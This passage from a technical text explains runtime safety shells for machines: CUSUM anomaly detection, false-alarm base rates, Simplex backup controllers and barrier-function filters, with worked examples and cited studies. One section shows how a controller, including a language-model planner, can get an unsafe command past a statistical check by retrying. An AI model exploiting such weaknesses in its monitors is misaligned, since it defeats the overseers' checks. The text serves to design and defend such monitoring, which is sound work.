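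*Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, 2016) tests this on a room-sized water treatment plant. A pump there adds hydrochloric acid when the water's pH rises above 7.05 and stops when it falls below 6.95. In the paper's very simple model of this stage, the pH falls by 0.1 per time step, starting 35 steps after the pump switches on, and rises by 0.1 per step, starting 20 steps after it switches off. If the pH drops below 5, the acid damages the filter membranes, pipes and sensors.

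The researchers then sent the controller false high pH readings, so that it kept the pump running. In a separate attack, they made the pump ignore stop commands while reporting that it had stopped. One detector judged each residual separately and another summed residuals over time, both with thresholds set for a false-alarm probability of 0.01. Both detectors caught the false readings, but only the cumulative one caught the pump attack, presumably because the error was small at each step but persistent.

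Urbina and colleagues report that most published detectors test one residual at a time, and *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (2017) repeats this observation. The experiments by Urbina's group suggest that this is a mistake, because cumulative tests better limited the damage a careful attacker could do at the same rate of false alarms. The section on defending the shell covers how attackers forge data to keep the residual small.

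The residual measures how far a machine's behavior departs from a physical model's prediction, so it can miss a dangerous state that a written rule could detect. If a drone follows a command to fly into a crane, its position matches the prediction at every step and the residual stays near zero. The shell needs a separate check on where the drone is going.

### How CUSUM adds up small deviations

The best-known cumulative test is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. It keeps a running total:

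S(t) = max(0, S(t-1) + x(t) - mean - k)

Here x(t) is the latest reading or residual, and the mean is its normal average. Subtracting the allowance k at every step keeps ordinary noise from accumulating. Taking the maximum with zero keeps the running total S from becoming negative during a long quiet period, which would delay a later alarm. The monitor raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold. A second total with the signs reversed detects falls.

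Suppose x is measured in standard deviations of its normal noise, k is 0.5 and the threshold is 5. If the mean rises by 1.5 and we ignore noise, each step adds 1.5 - 0.5 = 1 to S, which reaches 5 at step 5 and exceeds the threshold at step 6. A test that reacted only to single readings more than 3 units from the normal mean would never raise an alarm. CUSUM would miss a rise of 0.4, which is smaller than k, because S would stay at zero however long the rise lasted.

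The documentation of the statistics software SAS describes how to choose k and the threshold from the average run length, the expected number of readings before an alarm. This number should be long in normal operation and short after a change. If the noise is independent and normally distributed, a standard approximation for the settings above gives about 940 readings between false alarms, or one every minute and a half at ten readings a second. Raising the threshold to 12 increases the interval roughly a thousandfold, to about a million readings, but delays the noise-free alarm from step 6 to step 13. In practice the gain is often smaller, since real sensor noise tends to be correlated from one reading to the next.

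The higher threshold also misses more short rises. If the rise of 1.5 lasts only ten steps, S reaches 10, which triggers an alarm at a threshold of 5 but not at 12.

### Learned models of normal behaviour

When no rule or physical law supplies a reference, software can learn one from recordings of normal operation. The monitor then measures how far incoming data lies from the learned pattern, usually as a score that it compares with a threshold. The method can be as simple as CUSUM with a learned mean or as complex as a neural network.

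Furrer's sketch in *Cyber–Physical Systems* of a security shell for the MIL-STD-1553 aircraft data bus uses CUSUM in this way. *MIL-STD-1553 Intrusion Detection using CUSUM Algorithm* (Sachdev, 2022), a master's project at the University of Victoria, tested the approach on a simulated bus that linked a mission computer to a navigation unit, a display, a flight control computer and a keyboard. Ten minutes of normal operation produced 23,000 messages. Sachdev then ran six 30-second attacks from a rogue device and calculated four measurements from the traffic, including data volume, the gap between messages and the use of special "mode" commands. For each attack, the table gives the result for the measurement that Sachdev judged best.

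| Attack | Best measurement | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flood of messages to one device | Data volume | 100% | 0% |
| Flood of messages to all devices | Data volume | 100% | 0% |
| Copied message with a false altitude | Gap between messages | 100% | 2.17% |
| Invented data | Gap between messages | 100% | 2.56% |
| Command to shut down transmitters | Mode commands | 100% | 18.33% |
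| Invented data and shutdown command | Gap between messages | 100% | 0% |

These figures overstate how well the detector would work on a real aircraft, where nobody knows which attack is coming. Sachdev set the threshold separately for each attack and chose the best measurement after comparing the results. In the recording with the false altitude, one of the four measurements, data volume, detected nothing and had a false-positive rate of almost 40 per cent, so an alarm that went off whenever any measurement looked odd would have sounded much of the time. Sachdev leaves combining the measurements to future work. The samples are also small, as a rate of 2.17 per cent could be a single false alarm among 46 normal data points.

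The algorithm also differs from textbook CUSUM by adding up the change from each value to the next instead of the distance from a fixed mean. A lasting shift therefore counts only when it begins, and its contribution then fades. Sachdev scaled every measurement to run from 0 to 1 and used thresholds between 0.81 and 0.9, so an alarm needs a rapid rise across most of the range. This works for a flood of messages but loses CUSUM's main advantage, its sensitivity to small, persistent changes.

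Levy, Maman and colleagues (2022) offer stronger evidence because they tested *AnoMili* on two testbeds with real MIL-STD-1553 hardware. The system detects unauthorised devices on the bus, recognises each legitimate device by its fingerprint, looks for messages that do not fit their context, and explains its alarms. Every mechanism detected more than 99.45 per cent of cases, with few false positives. However, the bus's strict timetable makes it an unusually easy case for a learned detector.

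### Why most alarms can be false

If real dangers are rare, most of a shell's alarms can be false even when its false-positive rate is low. Suppose a shell makes ten checks a second and raises one false alarm per million checks. In 10,000 hours it makes 360 million checks and raises 360 false alarms. If one real danger occurs in that time and the shell catches it, 1 alarm in 361 is real. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to one per 360 million checks.

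*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) makes this argument for computer networks. In its example, a small network generates a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records. If a detector catches every intrusive record and raises one false alarm per 100,000 normal records, about two-thirds of its alarms are real. If it catches only 70 per cent of the intrusive records, 58 per cent of its alarms are still real. But if the false-alarm rate rises to one in a thousand, only about 2 per cent are real, even with perfect detection. The false-alarm rate therefore matters much more than the detection rate, which studies usually emphasise. Citing research on power stations, paper mills and other plants, Axelsson adds that most operators will have lost faith in a device by the time half its alarms are false.

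An automatic shell acts on every alarm, however many earlier ones were false. In the example above, it would intervene unnecessarily about once every 28 hours. That would be tolerable if each intervention briefly slowed a warehouse robot, but much less so if it brought a full train to an emergency stop.

Requiring several suspicious readings in a row, as in Schwenger's cross-check, reduces false alarms with little delay. If each check has one chance in a thousand of a false reading and the errors are independent, three in a row have one chance in a billion. The 360 million checks would then produce fewer than one false alarm on average. The two extra checks take 0.2 seconds, during which a car at 4 m/s travels 0.8 metres. However, errors are often not independent. Low sun can blind a camera for several seconds, making every check in that time fail. Voting between detectors, which Furrer recommends,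 has the same weakness if they all use that camera.

A shell can also match its response to the strength of the evidence. With the CUSUM settings above, it could slow the machine when S passes 5 and stop it only when S passes 12. The frequent false alarms would then only slow the machine.

### The case for learning and its limits

In *Cyber–Physical Systems*, Furrer argues for using machine learning against unforeseen faults. He sorts vulnerabilities into eight cases, according to whether the cause is known or hidden, whether it leads to a vulnerability predictably or by chance, and whether the vulnerability leads to harm predictably or by chance. He rates machine learning as more valuable in cases with more uncertainty, and concludes that modern systems need it because they contain all eight. The ratings are his own judgement, and he offers no measurements to support them.

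Another weakness of the argument is that a written check has to foresee only the effect of a fault, not its cause. The pH model in the water plant contained nothing about pumps that falsely report being off, yet the cumulative test detected one. The fixed dose limit in the Oldsmar example likewise applies whatever the cause of an excessive dose. Learning is most useful when engineers cannot describe the effect either, for instance when a bearing begins to sound wrong or a camera image no longer resembles anything in the training data.

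Even then, an unfamiliar situation may be safe, like the drone's harmless detour described earlier. A shell can partly avoid this problem by using the learned monitor to decide how far to trust a sensor and the safe set to determine how dangerous the state is. An unfamiliar camera image would then widen the safety margin instead of triggering an emergency landing. This limits the harm from false alarms but does not help detect dangerous situations that look familiar.

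Normal behaviour also changes with time. Suppose pump wear gradually raises the normal average reading in the CUSUM example by 0.6. Each reading then adds 0.1 to the sum, and the monitor raises a false alarm every 51 readings. Engineers can prevent these alarms by letting the monitor keep learning, as Furrer says many systems do. But a monitor that adapts to slow wear may also adapt to a slowly developing fault. Axelsson notes that an attacker could also gradually train the detector to treat an intrusion as normal.

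Finally, engineers have to show that the learned monitor itself works, and false alarms and missed dangers require different evidence. To be 95 per cent confident that false alarms occur less than once in a million independent checks, engineers need about three million checks without a false alarm, or 83 hours of representative operation at ten checks a second. To be equally confident that the monitor misses fewer than 1 danger in 100, they need to test it on about 300 independent dangers without a miss. Sachdev's detector caught all six attacks, but even if the attacks had been a random sample and the thresholds had been fixed in advance, that result would be consistent with a true detection rate of only 61 per cent. Simulation can supply hundreds more cases, but only of dangers that somebody has anticipated.

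## Switching to a trusted backup controller

A detector helps only if the shell can respond to its alarm with a safe action. The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s, keeps a second, simpler controller ready to take over the machine.

Switching to a trusted backup controller was first intended to make upgrades safe. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a factory whose researchers had found a way to improve both yield and quality. The line manager refused to install it because the technician who wrote the control programs had left, and the last attempt to change them had stopped production and cost thousands of dollars.

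Many plants ran three copies of their software and followed the majority, but this does not make upgrades safer. If engineers upgrade one copy, the other two outvote it, however good the upgrade. If they upgrade two and the new version has a bug, the two faulty copies outvote the old one. Simplex instead pairs different controllers, which may give different commands as long as both meet the same safety requirements. Similarly, an oxygen mask works less well than a pressurised cabin, but it delivers enough oxygen to keep passengers alive.

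Sha and colleagues demonstrated the idea on an inverted pendulum, a rod that a computer keeps balanced upright. They invited the audience to rewrite the control software while it ran and insert any bugs they liked. They report that these changes could improve control but never worsen it, though they give no measurements. In *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998) applied the architecture to a semiconductor manufacturing process that deposits thin films.

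### One control cycle

A Simplex shell connects the actuators to either the primary controller or the backup controller through a switch, and a decision module sets the switch. Each control cycle has four steps:

1. The sensors report the machine's state, and both controllers calculate a command.
2. The decision module predicts where the primary controller's command would take the machine by the end of the cycle.
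3. It checks whether the backup controller could still keep the machine safe from there.
4. If so, the switch sends the primary controller's command to the actuators. If not, it sends the backup's.

The backup controller's recovery region is the set of states from which it can keep the system safe. The shell must check that the system will still be in this region one cycle ahead, because a bad command acts for a whole cycle before the shell can intervene again.

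The car is 8 metres from a wall and can brake at 1 m/s², and the shell decides every 0.1 seconds. At 3.9 m/s the car can still stop. But if the primary controller then commands full acceleration for one cycle, the car reaches 4 m/s with 7.6 metres left and needs 8 metres to stop. Even if the backup then brakes fully, the car hits the wall at 0.9 m/s. For the car to be able to stop after one such cycle, the shell must switch to the backup at about 3.8 m/s.

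With this check, a machine that starts in the recovery region never leaves it, because in each cycle either the primary controller's command leads to another state in the region or the backup takes over and keeps the machine there.

*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) lists three ways to make the check. The decision module can simulate one step of the machine's motion. If the model allows for several outcomes, the module can calculate all the states the machine might reach. Or it can ignore the command and switch whenever the machine is so close to the edge of the region that some command could take it out within a cycle. Ignoring the command needs the least computation but causes more switches, because the module always assumes the worst command.

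A faulty primary controller can also take up so much processor time that the backup never runs. Sha and colleagues suggest giving the safety software a higher priority. In their design, the primary software can reach the rest of the system only through the safety software, which can therefore cut it off.

### Calculating what the backup can recover from

Engineers often find a recovery region with a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity V that only decreases while the backup controller is running. Because V never rises above its starting value, the set of all states where V is at most some constant c is forward invariant. This set is a valid recovery region if every state in it satisfies the safety constraints.

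Consider again the weight on a damped spring, whose position x1 and velocity x2 must each stay between -1 and 1. Suppose a motor can accelerate the weight by up to 1 in either direction, and the backup controller simply switches the motor off. The spring and damper then act alone. If x1' and x2' are the rates of change, the equations are

x1' = x2

x2' = -x1 - x2

Hobbs and colleagues use the function

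V = 1.2·x1² + 0.2·x1·x2 + 1.1·x2²

Its rate of change is

V' = 2.4·x1·x1' + 0.2·(x1'·x2 + x1·x2') + 2.2·x2·x2'

Putting in the two equations of motion gives

V' = 2.4·x1·x2 + 0.2·x2² - 0.2·x1² - 0.2·x1·x2 - 2.2·x1·x2 - 2.2·x2² = -0.2·x1² - 2·x2²

The terms in x1·x2 cancel. The rest is negative unless the weight is at rest in the middle, so V falls in every other state. On the curve V = 1, the position never exceeds 0.92 and the velocity never exceeds 0.96, so the region V ≤ 1 fits inside the limits.

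The same calculation gives the switching threshold for a shell that ignores the primary controller's commands. At full power, the motor can raise V by at most 0.66 per second, or about 0.07 in a 0.1-second cycle, so the shell is safe if it switches whenever V passes 0.93.

The region V ≤ 1 leaves out many states from which the backup would recover. At position 0.9 and velocity 0.3, V is 1.125, so the shell blocks any command that leads there. But with the motor off, the weight would coast to about 0.94, turn back and come to rest without breaking either limit. Even V ≤ 1.09, the largest ellipse of this shape that fits inside the limits, excludes this state.

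The backup can recover from about 94 per cent of the permitted square, according to an exact solution of the equations of motion, but the region V ≤ 1 covers only 69 per cent. The shell therefore keeps the primary controller out of just over a quarter of the states it could safely use. This matters most for machines that work best near their limits, such as a chemical reactor whose yield is highest just below its maximum temperature. Simulating the backup 1.4 seconds ahead would avoid the loss here, because the weight reaches the region V ≤ 1 within that time from every recoverable state.

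### Returning control to the primary

According to Phan and colleagues, traditional Simplex leaves the backup in control permanently after a switch, which keeps the machine safe but may prevent it from finishing its task. Shells that return control are either latched or unlatched. An unlatched shell returns control as soon as the danger condition clears. A latched shell waits for a separate release condition, such as a fixed time, a particular state or a decision by a human operator.

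Unlatched shells can switch back and forth rapidly, which engineers call chattering. Suppose the weight is at position 0.8 with velocity 0.35, and a faulty primary controller pushes outwards at full power in every cycle of 0.1 seconds. The first push would raise V from 0.96 to 1.01, so the shell switches the motor off and V falls to 0.93. The next push would raise V only to 0.97, so the shell allows it. A third push would raise V to 1.01 again, so the shell blocks it. The motor goes off and on in alternate cycles for half a second. Hobbs and colleagues warn that chattering can wear out actuators and make a ride unpleasant.

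The usual remedy is hysteresis, a gap between the threshold for taking control and the threshold for returning it. If the shell in this example waits until V has fallen to 0.5, the motor stays off for about 1.5 seconds. The weight moves smoothly, but the primary controller is not in control during that time.

Phan and colleagues propose that the shell return control to the primary controller when the state is far enough inside the switching boundary, or when a simulation shows that the primary controller would not trigger another switch within a set time. The one-cycle check still runs after the return, so a poorly chosen release condition reduces performance but not safety.

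### Dropping some of the original requirements

The original architecture needs a recovery region, a backup controller verified beforehand, and decision logic built for the particular machine. It also treats the primary controller as a black box that the shell cannot improve. Later versions relax these conditions. For example, the implicit safe sets described earlier use simulation instead of a precomputed recovery region.

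*Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* (2021) presents Black-Box Simplex, a design that does not need a verified backup. The backup can be an unverified planner or neural network that proposes a sequence of commands. Before each primary command, the shell simulates that command followed by the proposed sequence. If the whole path is safe and ends in a state from which the machine can remain safe, the shell stores the sequence and lets the primary command through. Otherwise it runs the last sequence that passed the test. A bad proposal can therefore cause an unnecessary intervention but not an accident, if the simulation model is right. The study applies the design to groups of robots and simulated F-16s.

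In Neural Simplex, a design by Phan and colleagues, the shell improves the primary controller, which is a neural network. While the backup is in control, the network keeps calculating commands, but the machine does not carry them out. The shell retrains the network on these commands, with a large penalty for any that would have taken the machine out of the recovery region.

Phan and colleagues compared two ways of training such networks on an inverted pendulum. One replaced each dangerous command with the backup's command and trained the network on the replacement. The other trained the network on the dangerous command, with a penalty. After a million training steps, they tested the networks from 1,000 random starting states. The networks trained on replacements gave a dangerous command in every test, and those trained with penalties gave none. A likely reason is that a network trained only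 on safe commands never learns which commands to avoid.

SOTER, a programming framework for robots, reduces the work of building the shell (Desai and Ghosh, 2018). A programmer declares a module with an uncertified controller, a certified one and a safety rule, and the framework guarantees that a well-formed module obeys its rule. A robot's software can contain many such modules, one around each untrusted component. *SOTER on ROS* (Shivakumar, Torfah and colleagues, 2020) adapted the framework to the widely used Robot Operating System and tested it in simulation with several surveillance robots. Each module still needs a certified controller and an accurate safety rule.

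*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan et al., 2026), a design for perception in self-driving cars, reduces the number of takeovers by the backup. When a command breaks a safety rule, the shell sends the primary software a report of the broken rule and requests a new command. The backup takes over only if the new command is also unsafe.

### Choosing among several backups

A designer can also enlarge the recovery region by supplying more than one backup. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues tested this in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (October 2026), using two backups on a delivery robot that had to stay within 1 metre of its path. The backup that drove at 1 m/s could recover from more states, while the one that drove at 1.5 m/s usually recovered faster.

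The recovery region also depends on how sharply the path bends. Before operation, the researchers divided the possible curvatures into narrow ranges and calculated a region for each. A single region covering all possible curvatures would be smaller. During operation, the shell estimates which curvatures the robot could meet while recovering and accepts only states that are safe for all of them. The primary controller keeps control as long as at least one backup could recover the robot. During a recovery, the shell changes backups only if the new one has a shorter maximum recovery time, so it cannot switch between them endlessly.

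The researchers first simulated the robot with the same equations they had used to calculate the regions, and reversed the primary controller's steering for three seconds. The shell looked one cycle, or 0.05 seconds, ahead. The robot stayed within the limit in all 4,000 runs, and its largest deviation was 0.98 metres. With both backups available, the primary controller kept control until the robot was on average 0.44 metres off its path, compared with 0.39 metres at the same speed when only the faster backup was available, a gain of about 12 per cent.

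The one-cycle check failed badly on the real robot. The researchers injected steering faults on three circular tracks of different curvature and varied the shell's lookahead. The table shows the largest deviation across the three tracks, in metres.

| Look-ahead | Slower backup | Faster backup | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 11.44 | 9.46 | 10.82 |
| 0.25 s | 1.69 | 2.31 | 1.96 |
| 0.50 s | 0.94 | 0.94 | 1.11 |
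| 0.75 s | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.58 |

The equations leave out wheel slip, actuator delay and limits on acceleration, so the real robot kept drifting after the simulated one would have turned back. Looking further ahead compensates for these errors by making the shell switch earlier. Jäger and colleagues found by trial how far ahead the shell needed to look, so the proof no longer covers that choice. With a look-ahead of 0.75 seconds, the shell intervened 70 times without a violation. If the interventions were independent, that is still consistent with a failure rate of about 4 per cent.

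The pair of backups also needed a larger margin than either backup alone. With a look-ahead of 0.5 seconds, the single backups never broke the limit, but the pair broke it in 3 of 43 interventions. These violations happened when the shell went straight to the faster backup. The extra margin may reduce the 12 per cent gain from the simulations, and the real-robot results do not show how much of the gain remained.

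In a final test, a neural network trained on recordings of manual driving steered the robot around an urban track. With a look-ahead of 0.6 seconds, the shell intervened about once per run, for at most 1.05 seconds, and the robot stayed within 0.42 metres of its path. The test had only three runs, and the researchers left out interventions at the start and end, which they attribute to discontinuities. The decision module took at most 4.1 milliseconds, well within its 50-millisecond cycle.

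### Machines without a good backup

The main objection to Simplex is that building a backup controller that can rescue the machine, and showing that it works, may be as hard as verifying the primary controller.

A backup controller's job is often much easier than the main controller's, because the backup only has to keep the machine safe. A delivery robot needs maps, cameras and planning software to find a front door, but it can become safe by stopping. Hobbs and colleagues mention other backup behaviors, such as circling for aircraft that cannot stop in the air and safe orbits for spacecraft.

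Even a simple backup can take a lot of work to verify. The delivery robot's model has only two state variables, its distance from the path and its heading error. Jäger and colleagues examined 24 versions of a simple path-following controller, and verifying one version took about 100 minutes on a laptop. They also changed the standard method for choosing how far ahead to steer, because its circular dependence on speed would have made the calculated region less precise. A machine with eight state variables would be far harder to analyse this way.

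Black-Box Simplex avoids this offline proof, but its simulations must finish within each control cycle, which Jäger and colleagues consider a risk on small onboard computers. Engineers also have to trust the model, which can be far from accurate, as in the delivery robot example.

Verification does not help if a machine has no simple safe manoeuvre. If a car stops in the fast lane of a motorway, the car behind may hit it. A better backup would have to change lanes and pull over, which requires detecting lane markings and other traffic. These are the same perception tasks that make the primary software hard to verify. Bansal and colleagues describe the limited performance of safety monitors as a major bottleneck. If a black-box backup never finds a safe sequence, the primary controller never gets control.

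Simplex therefore suits machines that are much easier to keep safe than to control well enough to do their jobs. Designers can estimate early whether a machine fits by checking how much of its normal operation lies inside the backup's recovery region. For the weight on the spring, the backup would repeatedly take over from a primary controller that often needs to reach position 0.95, even though that position is within the limits.

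## Correcting commands with a safety filter

A switch can only pass on the primary controller's command or discard it. When the weight on the spring comes near its limit, the shell turns the motor off completely, even if slightly less power would have been enough. A safety filter changes the command only as much as needed to keep the system in its safe set. Aerospace engineers also call it an active set invariance filter.

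### The smallest safe change

In each control cycle, the filter solves a small optimisation problem. Given the desired command u_des, it finds the command u that

minimises (u - u_des)²

subject to dh/dt + a·h ≥ 0

and to the limits of the actuators. Here h is the function that defines the safe set. It is zero on the boundary and positive inside, and its rate of change, dh/dt, depends on the command. On the boundary, the condition becomes dh/dt ≥ 0, so the system cannot cross. Further inside, h may fall, but no faster than a·h, so the system approaches the boundary more slowly as its margin shrinks. The constant a sets how early the filter acts. If some permitted command satisfies the condition at every state in the safe set, h is a control barrier function.

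For the car approaching the wall, h = -2·x1 - x2², which changes at the rate -2·x2·(1 + u). At positive speed, the condition therefore becomes

u ≤ -1 + a·h/(2·x2)

The table shows the result when the primary controller commands full throttle (u = 1) 8 metres from the wall, with a = 1. The last column is for an ideal switch that reacts instantly.

| Speed (m/s) | h | Highest command allowed | Filter's command | Switch's command |
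|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 7 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 1 |
| 3.8 | 1.56 | -0.8 | -0.8 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | -1 | -1 | -1 |

At this distance, the filter starts to reduce full throttle at about 2.5 m/s. It would start at 3.6 m/s with a = 5 and at 0.8 m/s with a = 0.2.

Suppose the car starts from rest 8 metres from the wall and the primary controller holds full throttle throughout. With the switch, the car reaches 2.8 m/s, brakes fully over the last 4 metres and stops at the wall after 5.7 seconds. With the filter, it reaches 2.2 m/s and never brakes harder than 0.8 m/s². After 6 seconds it is about 10 centimetres from the wall and creeping forward. Hobbs and colleagues simulated a similar run from 1.75 metres and also found that the filter was gentler but slightly more conservative.

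### When no command satisfies the condition

Inside the car's safe set, the filter always has a solution, because full braking makes dh/dt zero and a·h is never negative there. This holds only if h matches the real brakes. If the brakes can deliver only 0.5 m/s², the car cannot provide the 0.8 m/s² that the filter requires at 3.8 m/s. A second rule might also conflict with the filter's condition, for example by forbidding braking harder than 0.5 m/s² when a lorry is close behind. Outside the safe set, at 8 metres and 5 m/s, the condition requires braking at 1.9 m/s², which is beyond the car's limit.

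In all these cases, the optimisation has no solution. Hobbs and colleagues therefore advise keeping a backup controller, although a filter with an explicit safe set does not otherwise need one.

A designer can also choose an h that the command does not affect directly. If h is the distance to the wall, its rate of change is minus the speed, whatever the command, so the filter has nothing to adjust until the car reaches the wall. For such an h, engineers use high-order barrier functions, which also limit how quickly the rate of change may change.

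### Backup barrier functions

For complex machines, it is hard to find an h for which a solution always exists. Backup barrier functions avoid this by using the implicit safe set described earlier. In each cycle, the shell applies the condition at points along the simulated backup manoeuvre. Because the current command shifts the whole simulated path, h can be the plain safety rule, such as the distance to the wall. A further condition keeps the end of the path in the backup set.

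For the car at 8 metres and 3 m/s, with a = 1, the condition for the point τ seconds ahead is

u ≤ 5/τ - 3 + τ/2

The tightest limit comes at about 3.2 seconds, where u may be at most 0.16, almost the same as the 0.17 from the explicit formula.

Van Wijk and colleagues explain that a solution always exists inside the implicit safe set if the designer replaces a·h with a suitable increasing function of h. A multiple of h may not be enough. At 4 m/s and the same distance, a = 1 gives a limit of about -1.2, which is beyond full braking at -1, although full braking would still be safe. The shell would then have to run the backup manoeuvre directly.

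In 2025, van Wijk and colleagues published a closed-form solution, meaning a formula that replaces the numerical solver. It mixes the two controllers' commands:

u = (1 - μ)·u_des + μ·u_backup

The weight μ is the smallest value between 0 and 1 that satisfies every condition. At each point on the path, let p be the left side of the condition under the desired command, and let q be the amount by which the backup command would raise p. Then μ is the largest value of -p/q among the points where q is positive, or zero if all these values are negative.

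In the explicit condition for the car at 3 m/s, full throttle gives p = -12 + 7 = -5, and full braking raises this by q = 12. Therefore μ = 5/12, and the command is 1 - 2·(5/12) ≈ 0.17, as before. The formula matches the ordinary filter here because the two controllers command opposite extremes, so mixing them can produce any permitted command.

The formula also reduces the number of equations to simulate from n + n² to 3n, or from 72 to 24 for the eight-variable aircraft. Van Wijk and colleagues simulated an aircraft whose primary controller tried to fly through an invisible fence. An earlier blending method, which sets μ with a hand-tuned curve, made the aircraft roll back and forth along the fence, while the new formula kept it steady. However, the formula uses the same weight for every actuator, so if only the roll command is dangerous, it also changes the pull-up command, which an ordinary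 filter could leave unchanged.

These methods assume that the shell knows the state exactly. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) allows for errors in the estimated state by tightening the condition at each point on the path. Its simplest error bound grows exponentially with time, like the earlier bound on drift from disturbances, so the paper suggests using it only for short horizons.

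### Filters learned from data

When a machine sees its surroundings through a camera, engineers may be unable to write down h. They can instead train a neural network to estimate how safe a state is. Some researchers then try to prove that the network meets the barrier condition, since without such a proof the guarantee becomes statistical. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) does this by calculating bounds on a network's output over a whole region of inputs at once.

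Learned safety filters usually hand control to a learned safe policy when the predicted safety of a command falls below a fixed threshold. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, point out that a fixed threshold is unreliable because the network's errors are larger in situations that were rare in its training data. Their filter adjusts the threshold during operation. After each step, it compares the predicted safety value with one recalculated from the new observation and records any overestimate. It then subtracts a high percentile of these past errors from the next prediction. If an error exceeds the amount subtracted, the filter uses a higher percentile, which makes it more cautious.

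The method guarantees that, in the long run, errors exceed the allowance in no more than a chosen share of steps. With a target of 5 per cent and an adjustment rate of 0.05, for example, the paper's formula gives an average error rate of at most 6 per cent after 2,000 steps, or 200 seconds at ten steps a second. Huriot and colleagues call this a soft guarantee. An error can still happen at the worst possible moment. The filter also measures errors against the same learned function, so it can miss a danger that the network consistently estimates wrongly. The guarantee does not show that the learned safe policy is safe, either. In two simulated driving tasks, the method still had fewer safety violations than a fixed threshold, especially in unfamiliar situations.

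Other methods calibrate the filter before use. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) combines several learned filters and derives a statistical guarantee for the whole system, including the switching. More test runs make the guarantee more reliable. *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (2026) verifies and uses a learned filter only where the robot's estimates of its surroundings are likely to be reliable. In a simulated encounter between a vehicle and a pedestrian, this filter rejected fewer commands than one with a standard calibration.

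### Controllers that try again after a rejection

A statistical check can fail if the primary controller may keep trying. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, analyse controllers that propose many commands and carry out the first one that passes, as planners based on language models often do. Suppose a check wrongly accepts 5 per cent of unsafe commands. If every proposal is unsafe and the errors are independent, the probability that at least one passes is

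1 - (1 - 0.05)^k

after k tries. This is 40 per cent for 10 tries and 92 per cent for 50. The controller does not have to be malicious. Even Synergistic Simplex, which requests one new command after a rejection, would raise the probability to almost 10 per cent if it relied on such a check. If the check makes the same error on every command, however, retrying adds no risk.

The remedy is to certify a whole set of commands in advance and bound the probability that the set contains any unsafe command. Wan and colleagues prove that bounding this probability is necessary and sufficient to limit the risk of executing an unsafe command proposed by an arbitrary controller, including one that has access to the true state and the certified set and plans its proposals over time.

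Ordinary barrier filters already meet this requirement if the model is correct and the shell knows the state. For the car at 8 metres and 3 m/s, the filter allows every command up to 0.17, and repeated attempts at full throttle do not change that limit. Repeated attempts do not affect a Simplex switch with an exact check either. Learned filters are more vulnerable. Wan and colleagues note that a calibration based on one controller's normal behaviour does not automatically hold for another. The running average in Huriot's method avoids this dependence, but it limits only how often errors occur, not when they occur.

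The result also requires that the controller reach the actuators only through the shell and be unable to weaken the check. A shell that skipped the check whenever the controller reported high confidence would offer no protection against a controller that always reported high confidence. Finally, the shell needs a backup that engineers have shown beforehand to be safe.

If the state is uncertain, the shell can allow only commands that are safe in every state consistent with its sensor readings. Suppose the car is moving at 3 m/s and its distance reading of 8 metres could be wrong by half a metre. The highest permitted command then falls from 0.17 to 0, because the true distance could be 7.5 metres. If the check is deterministic, the probability of a violation is at most Γ + η, where Γ is the probability that the true state ever leaves the estimated range and η is the remaining risk in the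 backup and its safety proof.

Γ has to cover the whole period of operation. If an estimator fails on average once in a million steps and runs ten steps a second, adding up the risk over an hour gives an upper bound of 3.6 per cent on the chance of at least one failure. The estimated range must also cover all state variables together. If each of 13 variables independently has a 95 per cent chance of lying within its range, the chance that all of them do is only 51 per cent.

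Better algorithms cannot overcome missing information. Suppose a command is safe in one state and unsafe in another, and the shell's observations in the two states are hard to tell apart. Wan and colleagues prove that

α + β + δ ≥ 1

where α is the probability of certifying an unsafe command in the dangerous state, β is the probability of rejecting the safe command in the harmless state, and δ measures how different the observations are, from 0 for identical to 1 for fully distinguishable. For example, a white lorry against a bright sky might look almost like an empty road to a camera, with δ = 0.1. If the shell may wrongly accept "continue" only 1 per cent of the time, it must reject it on at least 89 per cent of empty roads. A designer can avoid this by proving that the dangerous state cannot occur, by using only commands that are safe in both states, or by handing control to the backup.

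The result is theoretical, and the paper reports no experiments. The result also assumes a single shell between the controller and the actuators, so machines with separate shells for different actuators need further analysis.

### Choosing between a filter and a switch

Dunlap, Hibbard and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking*, tested both approaches with explicit and implicit safe sets. In their simulation, an aggressive primary controller steered one spacecraft towards another while the shell enforced speed limits. The times are averages over 100 simulations, expressed relative to the fastest shell.

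| Type of shell | Relative time | Behaviour near the limit | Needs gradients | Needs a backup controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch, explicit set | 1.00 | Stays on the boundary | No | Yes |
| Filter, explicit set | 3.25 | Slows before the boundary | Yes | Only if no solution exists |
| Switch, implicit set | 11.31 | Chatters | No | Yes |
| Filter, implicit set | 13.33 | Slows before the boundary | Yes | Yes |

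All four methods kept the spacecraft within its limits. Simulating the backup manoeuvre accounted for most of the extra time, so with an implicit set, a filter takes only about 18 per cent longer than a switch.

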